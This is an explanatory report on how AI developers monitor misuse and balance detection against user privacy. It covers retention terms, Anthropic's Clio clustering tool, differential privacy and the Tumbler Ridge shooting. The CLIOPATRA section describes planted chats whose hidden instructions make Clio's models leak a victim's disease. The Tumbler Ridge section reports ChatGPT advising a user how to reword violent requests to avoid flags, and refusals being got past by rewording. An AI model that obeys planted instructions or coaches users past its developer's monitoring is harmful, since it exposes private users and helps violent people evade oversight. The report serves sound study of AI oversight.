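# Monitoring AI misuse: user privacy and the ability to act on individual cases

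## What can a developer see, and what can it do about what it sees?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large models and also run them as services. Every request to these services, and every answer, passes through computers that the developer controls. This isn't the case when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. Most people use the services to write, program or look things up, but some use them to prepare frauds, break into computers, make sexual images of children or plan violence, and developers look for these users.

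Developers monitor use in two ways. Aggregate monitoring reports only patterns across many users, with safeguards against revealing any one of them. Other monitoring leads to individual action, meaning any step taken against or for one user, from a warning or a ban to a report to the police. Individual action requires linkability, which means that somebody can trace a finding back to an account or a named person.

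### Three levels of identifiability

In an invented case, a man opens a free chatbot account with a throwaway e-mail address. On Monday he complains about the managers who fired him from a warehouse. On Tuesday he asks when warehouses usually change shifts, and on Wednesday how long police take to reach an industrial estate outside a town. On Thursday he writes that he has bought what he needs and that the managers will not see the weekend. Each of the first three messages could be innocent on its own, but the four together are much harder to read that way.

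By studying patterns of use, the company's analysts might learn that conversations mixing workplace grievances with questions about police response have become more common, but not that this man exists. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that research runs of Clio, its tool for summarising use in bulk, give employees no raw conversations and report a finding only when it covers some minimum number of users. That minimum protects small groups, so it also hides one man planning an attack.

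At the account level, staff can put his activity from Monday to Thursday in order, which is the first point where anyone could recognise the plan. The account is pseudonymous, meaning staff can connect its activity over time without knowing his legal name.

The last level is the named person. Sometimes the company already has the name, from a payment or an ordinary e-mail address, and sometimes the user has typed it into the chat. Technical data can also help identify the user. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists device identifiers, IP addresses (the numbers that locate a connection on the internet) and the home or work addresses in a user's Google account among the data the company collects. Governments also ask companies for user data. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, they made 620 requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests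 in the first half of 2026.

Inside a company, the levels are separated mostly by permission. Anthropic runs a second version of Clio for safety work and acknowledges that its results can be traced to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may see those results. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its Foundry service, lets its reviewers retrieve flagged material by request number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, for the company's most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default, and every exception is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Such controls make casual snooping difficult and leave evidence of it, but each company sets the rules for its own staff and can change them.

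### What each level permits

A developer that sees a pattern can change the product by retraining the model to refuse a type of request, or by adjusting the filters that screen requests and answers. The man in the example might then get a refusal on Wednesday, but nobody would check on him. A crime novelist who asked the same question would also get a refusal.

A developer that can link activity to an account can act on one user without affecting others. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists escalating measures for the Gemini API, through which other companies' software calls Google's models: an e-mail asking about the use, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, account closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar measures, including warnings and restrictions on sharing content. Both companies offer an appeal, and none of these steps requires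 the user's legal name.

To keep a banned person out, a developer has to recognise them when they return with a new e-mail address, which means keeping some identifying information about them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that after a serious violation the company may ban the user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. But a ban only removes access to the chatbot, and the person can still do harm without it. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the 2026 school shooting in that Canadian town.

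A developer can also contact somebody close to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adults nominate one such person. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and if they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short notice with no transcript. OpenAI doesn't need to work out who the user is, because the user has already named the contact. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive a similar alert, and OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) limits what they are told to the information that they or emergency responders need to protect the child. Neither arrangement would do much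 about the man in the example, because he threatens other people and has nominated nobody.

The remaining option is a referral, in which a developer decides to tell the police or another outside body about a user without having been asked. The standard a case must meet first is called the referral threshold. OpenAI sets its threshold at an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and applies it flexibly because a user may never spell out the target, the means and the time. The Thursday message, read after the other three, would be a strong candidate for referral. A referral helps most when it includes a name or a place. With only an account and an IP address, officers must first find out whose connection it was, and in this case they would have only until the weekend.

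Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a different route. US law requires developers to report apparent cases, so companies don't apply a threshold of their own. The volume is also far larger. OpenAI says it made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the national clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026.

### Flags and human review

No company has enough staff to read everything, so software screens it first. An automated classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories, marks conversations or accounts for possible misuse. This mark is called a flag. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Complaints from other users can also reveal possible misuse.

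When software flags an exchange as suspicious, trained reviewers at OpenAI read it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because software can pick up alarming words but miss what the writer meant by them. The reviewers may dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to judge the risk. At Microsoft, an AI model first reviews a sample of the suspicious prompts and answers, and people step in where necessary.

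In the example, the company's monitoring probably flags Thursday's message but not Monday's. Whoever reviews Thursday's message needs the earlier three to judge it, and can read them only if the company still has them.

### How long the evidence lasts

Retention is how long a developer keeps conversations, flags and identifying data. Once the company has erased a conversation, reviewers cannot reread it when a later message makes it look suspicious, the police cannot obtain it from the company, and a user cannot cite it when appealing a ban. If the company never stored the text, software can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare requests made on different days. Anthropic gives a technical example of the same difficulty, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one gets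 through. The attack shows up only when software compares the requests with one another.

Terms differ sharply between products. In consumer chat the user controls most deletion, subject to exceptions, as in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. API customers are usually businesses, and their data mostly expires on a clock. That is the default in OpenAI's API terms and in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. On its cloud platform, Google logs most use of its own models only after a classifier finds something suspicious. These terms were current in late 2026:

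| Service | Ordinary retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days. Longer for security or legal obligations |
| Anthropic: Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Classifier scores: up to 7 years |
| Google: Gemini Apps | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats: 72 hours. Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |
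| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. No content for approved customers |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Flagged material as on personal plans. Different terms by agreement |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Google: Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log without suspicious activity | Suspicious prompts: up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt |
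| Microsoft: Foundry | A sample, for human review, after signs of abuse | No storage for review if Microsoft has approved modified monitoring |

If the man deletes his chats on Friday, they disappear from his screen immediately but may stay on the company's systems for some weeks. A detective who asks for them two months later may find nothing, unless a classifier flagged them in time or the company was legally required to keep them.

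Longer retention periods can leave staff or reviewers with only part of the information about a case. Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for five years after it has deleted the conversation, so its staff could know that software once marked an account as dangerous but be unable to check the text. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. A contractor who came across the warehouse plan would be able to read it but not see which account it came from.

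### Business contracts with no retention

Developers offer zero data retention to customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms, which often cannot let a supplier keep their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as keeping neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the arrangement never applied to ChatGPT's personal plans. It covers only content, so the developer still knows which customer it is billing. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, for manual review and reporting.

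More capable models have strained this arrangement. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its strongest models, arguing that some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to every version of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including those that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI also accepted that it needs some context over time to detect risks, but proposed to get it without seeing the text.

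Its method, Private Safety Processing, keeps conversations on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. When it finds one, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity and can restrict access on that basis, while the customer receives the full alert and investigates. Anthropic followed in September with a similar design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud account, and flags go straight to the customer's staff. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Anthropic has also let some eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention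 during the changeover.

Anthropic may withdraw the temporary exemption in response to misuse. OpenAI may end zero retention for a particular customer and model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read what the classifiers flag. Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or OpenAI's flagship models. Under Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers can avoid this logging for the OpenAI models only if their project is approved, and OpenAI makes that decision.

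Suppose the man still works at the warehouse and types the same four messages into his employer's AI assistant, under one of these newer contracts. The developer might receive only a category and a severity. It might also receive nothing, since the examples Anthropic has published of what its system looks for are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. His employer would have the text and very likely his name, so it could call the police or send someone to talk to him that afternoon. It could also learn what any other employee had told the assistant about an illness, a union or a plan to resign.

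To warn the warehouse managers or get help to the man, someone must be able to connect the messages to him. The same ability allows a mistaken reviewer, a thief with stolen credentials or a government with a legal demand to identify a user who has done nothing wrong. A design can change who holds the link between messages and users, how long it lasts and what evidence someone needs before using it, but innocent users can still be exposed as long as the link exists.

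## How can a developer find misuse without people reading conversations?

A developer can have software read a large sample of conversations and show staff only descriptions of groups of them. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published its design and test results in *Clio*. It has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic built it to find uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for, so it derives its categories from the conversations, whereas a classifier flags only what it was trained to recognise.

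### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, often several hundred thousand or more. A small, cheap language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. The designers call these answers facets. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.

Software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the answers into what may be thousands of groups around central points. In one chat from a public collection, somebody asked how to make a father in a modified version of Minecraft. The model summarised this as a request for help creating a father character, and Clio put it in a group about video game development.

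A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group, plus some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions again say to omit private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model grades each remaining description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3. Analysts browse the remaining groups as a map or as a tree with broad subjects at the top and narrow ones underneath. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

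### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's groups on invented conversations whose correct categories they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories and had Claude fill them with narrower topics and 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio formed its own groups and then assigned each group to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the chats in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was at least 92% in every language.

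Accuracy dropped to 84% on a similar set of chats about unethical or dangerous subjects, such as drug manufacturing. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping categories. The 84% figure is more relevant to finding misuse, but even that comes from a simplified test in which Claude sorted conversations that Claude had written to fit one topic each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly a tenth of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and Clio assigns each conversation to only one group.

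The descriptions also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are, because Clio's instructions favour labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is. The groups are more useful as leads for somebody to check.

### The spam accounts

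One such lead was a large group of conversations, from many different accounts, with requests to Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer who read just one would have seen an ordinary marketing task. When staff investigated the accounts together, they concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce search-engine spam, and banned them.

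Clio also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that text-matching software would have missed, but Clio detected them because it groups conversations by meaning. Tamkin and colleagues describe the cases briefly and don't report how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so the cases show that Clio can catch coordinated abuse but not how often it does.

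Anthropic has also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems at risky moments, including the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer and the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, Claude picked out conversations about US politics, Clio grouped them, and staff looked through the groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

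Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers. Claude rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and analysts compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged job applications, programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed translations of sexually explicit text. Engineers can fix errors like these without knowing who wrote the conversations, but Anthropic had to identify the spammers' accounts to ban them.

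### When staff can trace a group to accounts

Anthropic lets a few authorised staff trace the results of safety runs to accounts, and it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check for those runs. The analysis doesn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements. When a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking the usage policy. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone just because their conversations appear in a suspicious group. In the researchers' manual checks, about 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there, so automatic bans would hit some innocent users.

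Research runs can also help enforcement indirectly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, used the tool to study Claude usage. When a research run turns up violations, Anthropic routinely passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team. The team then knows that some form of misuse exists, but would need other data to find out who is responsible.

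Clio can find coordinated misuse before anyone reads a conversation, but people read some conversations before Anthropic acts. Clio is a poor tool for finding the man in the warehouse example, even with the safeguards off. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds patterns across many conversations and isn't useful for a single case of extreme misuse.

### Can a description expose one person?

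In the privacy test, an AI grader rated material from 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation, compared with about 1.5% after the first summary. The grader gave none of the final group descriptions a score of 3 or below. The researchers had tested the grader on 1,237 examples, about half of them with invented private details inserted, and it judged 98% correctly. The privacy test measured accidental leaks, since nobody was trying to make Clio reveal anything.

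In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried an attack on a copy of Clio they built themselves. They gave it 1,000 chats from a public collection plus one invented medical chat to represent the victim's. Their attacker knows the victim's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease.

The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the known details, so that Clio is likely to group them with the victim's chat. Hidden instructions in the planted chats tell Clio's models to preserve those details and to name the disease in the group's description. Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, so it publishes the description only if a genuine chat joins the planted ones. This minimum is meant to hide individuals, but here the attacker can use it to infer that the one genuine chat in a published group is probably the victim's.

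The attacker can decline to guess when no matching description appears. Under that rule, the results depended heavily on which models ran the copy of Clio:

| Models running Clio | Victims whose disease the attacker named | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% in the paper's summary comes from Qwen models, for which nobody had tuned Clio's instructions. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attacker named the disease of only 2% of victims, despite knowing five symptoms for each. Every one of those answers was right, though, so a low average rate would not lessen the harm to the people exposed. In a separate test, Clio's privacy grader failed to flag any of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top mark.

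When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it published an outside audit, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions produced in the research pilot. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

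It considers the planted-chat attack possible but impractical, because it announces a sample's dates only after the study, planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling, and staff check every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed an outsider working from published results, so it doesn't rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and there are already reports of malicious users sending conversations to Claude in bulk.

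Random sampling looks like the strongest of Anthropic's defences. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker needs to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's chat still has only one chance in a thousand of being included. Clio also caught a flood of similar chats from many accounts in the spam case. The attack would be more practical if a developer studied all the conversations from a small group, or published results often enough to give an attacker many tries.

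### Differential privacy

Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, and CLIOPATRA works by giving them different instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reports, and it doesn't depend on the models.

Let D be a set of records, and let D′ be the same set with one person's record added or removed. M is an analysis that includes some deliberate randomness, and S is any set of results it might produce. The analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

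P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the "risk multiplier" because including a person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome that person fears by at most this factor. At ε = 0 the multiplier is 1 and the person's data make no difference. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

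Analysts usually stay within the limit by adding random noise to the counts. If 40 conversations mention a subject, the system might report 38 or 43, so a reader cannot tell whether any particular conversation was counted.

Suppose a developer builds an alarm on such an analysis, to warn that somebody is planning an attack. Without the man from the warehouse in the data, the alarm sounds 1% of the time. At ε = 1, adding his conversations can raise that to at most 2.7%, so anyone who hears the alarm learns very little from it.

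Making the alarm more sensitive doesn't help, because the limit also applies to how often it stays silent. If the alarm catches him nine times in ten, it stays silent 10% of the time when he is there. It can then stay silent at most 27% of the time when he is not there, so at least 73% of those runs produce a false alarm. Better software can't change this, because a strict guarantee rules out reliably detecting one person.

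A looser privacy guarantee would let the developer catch him. Catching him 90% of the time with a false alarm rate of only 1% would require a risk multiplier of at least 90, or an ε of about 4.5, and the same multiplier would apply to every innocent user.

The differential privacy guarantee covers only the results that the analysis releases. A developer that has kept readable logs can publish differentially private statistics and still search those logs for dangerous users.

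### Why fifty accounts are easier to detect than one

The limit is weaker for a group of related records. Removing one account from the data can change the probability of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing a network of k coordinated accounts can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). This property is called group privacy.

If ε is a strict 0.1, each account counts as one record, and the alarm sounds 1% of the time without the network, then one account can raise that rate to at most 1.1%, ten accounts to 2.7%, and thirty to about 20%. With fifty accounts the limit reaches 99%, so the guarantee hardly restricts the alarm. A report could therefore reveal a spam network of fifty accounts while hiding each account in it, though the developer still has to design an analysis that picks up the right pattern.

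The same arithmetic weakens the protection of innocent people who use a chatbot often. A guarantee that covers single conversations gives someone with fifty conversations only the protection of a fifty-member group. Google's Urania, a differentially private system modelled on Clio, has this weakness. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) leaves a guarantee that covers all of one user's conversations as an open problem.

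### What the guarantee costs in practice

Urania follows Clio's steps but adds noise when it locates the groups and counts their members. For each group, a model picks keywords from a fixed list, and each conversation can contribute only a limited number. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations. A hidden instruction in a planted chat can therefore influence which listed words appear, but it cannot make that model copy out somebody's message.

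All this makes the descriptions vaguer. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public chats and compared the topics. Urania covered 72% of the topics in the Clio-style results at the loosest privacy setting, but only 8% at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. One conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but gave both systems very low marks when it scored their descriptions separately.

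In their own leakage test, the researchers found only a small benefit from Urania. They invented 100 conversations, included a sensitive medical one in half of the runs, and used a simple detector to predict from the descriptions whether it was included. The detector scored 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is chance.

In a harder test, CLIOPATRA (Annamalai and colleagues) attacked a version of Urania. At ε = 25, the attack's share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. At ε = 50, it was 65% with Claude and still 100% with Qwen. Both settings are so loose that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, and using a list of diseases as the keywords made the attack easier. The looser setting failed with Qwen, which shows that the words "differentially private" mean little without the value of ε.

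Strict privacy settings are more usable with larger samples, because noise that would hide the patterns in a hundred conversations barely affects a million. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept total ε to 0.04 or less, a risk multiplier of about 1.04, and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They obtained roughly 800 groups, covering uses from product photographs to social media trends, without looking at any individual prompt or image.

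But they were looking for popular uses. At ε = 0.04, 50 coordinated conversations could raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most 7.4%. A guarantee this strict would hide small networks as well as individuals.

Rare subjects tend to disappear from such reports, because a system that discovers categories from the data keeps only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill the gaps by asking a model to suggest missing categories from general knowledge. On a public collection of chats, its accuracy on factual questions about the data was an average of 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. A developer could use this approach to make sure that nerve agents, for example, appear on the list even if hardly anyone asks about them. But the noise would still hide the difference between nobody asking and one person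 asking, and the model might not suggest a category for a new kind of misuse.

Adding noise to the results also doesn't stop staff from looking at the data while the analysis runs. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor designed to keep even the operator out. Google applies the method to AI features that run on people's own devices (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

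### Guarantees that leave some people out

Researchers faced the conflict between detection and privacy long before chatbots became common. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes finding unusual records and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks", so it counts the unusual records without identifying them. Health officials had accepted a similar limit when they tested leftover blood for HIV with the names removed. *DPOAD* (2022) treats some weakening of the privacy guarantee as inevitable for accurate detection, and fully protects only a set percentage of the data.

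Kearns and colleagues propose dividing people into a protected group and a targeted group, such as terrorists or carriers of a dangerous infection, and applying the privacy guarantee only to the protected group. Their algorithm starts from a known target and searches that person's contacts. When it runs out of leads, it adds noise to its ranking of whom to investigate next. It reports only confirmed targets. In experiments on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search with no privacy protection.

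The guarantee prevents outsiders from working out an innocent person's contacts by watching who gets arrested. The agency running the search still holds everybody's contacts, and it learns that a person is innocent only by investigating them. Similarly, a chatbot developer that adopted this approach would need a person or software to read what the man from the warehouse wrote before treating him as a target, and to read the crime novelist's questions before ruling the novelist out.

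## How do developers act on individual users now, and where has it gone wrong?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, action against a single user normally starts when a classifier flags a conversation. Reviewers read it, and a person decides whether the company will ban the user, tell the police, do both or do nothing.

The outcome of a case can depend on four things. The first is whether software detects the conversation, and the second is whether someone reads it and works out what the user meant. The third is the company's referral threshold, which determines whether it tells the police. The fourth is whether a banned user returns under a new account, which can undo a decision the company made months earlier. Little of this is public, so outsiders learn about individual cases mostly from journalists, police reports and lawsuits.

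### What the companies publish

OpenAI described its stages of review and their consequences in an April 2026 statement. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. Once reviewers establish a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. Reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information, and are bound by confidentiality. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

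The statement leaves out most of the information an outsider would need to judge the process. It doesn't give the number of reviewers, the "structured criteria" they use in an in-depth investigation, or the rank of the person who makes the final decision to call the police. It also sets no limit on how long a flagged conversation may wait before somebody reads it. Trusted-contact alerts have a one-hour target, but the April statement gives no similar target for threats against other people.

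OpenAI has since added some measures short of a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming somebody. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. For child sexual abuse, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced prompts that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. A pause may make it easier for OpenAI to keep following a worrying case than a ban would, because the user has less reason to open a new account.

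Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows the company to give personal data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is less specific than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard. Anthropic could report somebody who planned to burn down an empty barn next spring, but OpenAI's standard would not cover that person. Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to reporting anybody, and users can't tell from it which statements would lead to a report to the police.

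Brinsa (2026), who writes about chatbot failures, makes this complaint at length in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Brinsa accepts that Anthropic had reason to report the two threats described below, but objects that its policies don't explain who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers read and don't pass on. In November 2026, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *AI Accomplices?* by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno. They looked for the same details in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about their handling of violent content.

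Anthropic discloses more about organised misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains case studies of operations that its Threat Intelligence team stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. Anthropic says it shared intelligence in each case with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". The document has seven categories, from cyber operations to biological misuse, but none for a lone user who threatens to shoot somebody. Details of how Anthropic handles such a user come largely from police officers who received its reports.

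The last measure Google lists for its Gemini API is closing the account. A lawsuit is now under way over how Google handled flags on one consumer account.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had written extensively about gun violence scenarios. Eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The flag led to a human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether it warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account.

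The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI, based on what it could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. These reasons are slightly different, because a person can pose a serious risk without having typed out a plan.

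The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, including those banned over violence, but it missed this account. O'Leary acknowledged in a letter that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that she then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. About 25 more people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

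### What journalists reported about the second account

For seven months the public knew almost nothing about what the attacker had written on the second account. In September 2026 Mark Follman of Mother Jones published an article describing the chats from both accounts. The article doesn't disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out. In Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Follman says he reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoke to several people with knowledge of the matter.

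According to Follman, the attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. ChatGPT explained why the earlier material was flagged and advised on how to word violent requests to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused to answer, but the attacker got past the refusals by repeating or rewording the request. The chats covered firearms, explosives, long fantasies about mass killing and becoming notorious. The attacker also uploaded graphic images of violence. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about what time of day school shootings happen.

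Follman says OpenAI declined to answer any questions about this reporting, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Without that answer, nobody outside the company can tell what went wrong after the ban. If the software flagged the new chats, reviewers may have misjudged them, or may not have known about the June ban because the two accounts weren't linked. If the software never flagged the chats, detection also failed, and an OpenAI model may have helped the user get past OpenAI's own monitoring.

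### Why the threshold decided the June case

The second account matters less to the decision in June 2025. By then, detection had worked, people had read the material, and some of them were worried enough to argue for calling the police. The case wasn't referred because it didn't meet the threshold. The best evidence for this is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its new criteria. The chats haven't changed since then, so the difference must lie in the standard and how reviewers apply it.

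OpenAI loosened the standard to cover users who never spell out a plan. It also brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine the criteria. The letter dates that work to "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the attack. If so, OpenAI was already revising the rule it had followed when it didn't report the June case to the police. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the older rule. Such a review would have required OpenAI to keep the chats, which is one practical argument for retaining the most serious cases longer.

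OpenAI's claim that it would now make the referral calls for some caution. The company made the claim sixteen days after the shooting, when ministers were demanding changes and everybody knew how the case had ended. Outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI has published neither the detailed criteria nor the June chats. A fairer test would be to give experienced reviewers a mix of old cases, with the outcomes hidden, and see which they would refer.

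It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. Local police already knew of the attacker's instability. *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that they had been called to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also apparently made a Roblox game simulating a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (Diab, 2026) urges readers to consider how well the police knew her before blaming OpenAI.

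This history supports either conclusion. Officers already had reasons for concern and might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it. But OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, other platforms knew about the game and the posts, and the police knew about the fire. A referral would have told the police about the scenarios, so they would have had at least two of these pieces of information. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026), and it may establish what the police would have done with a referral.

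### What a ban does without a referral

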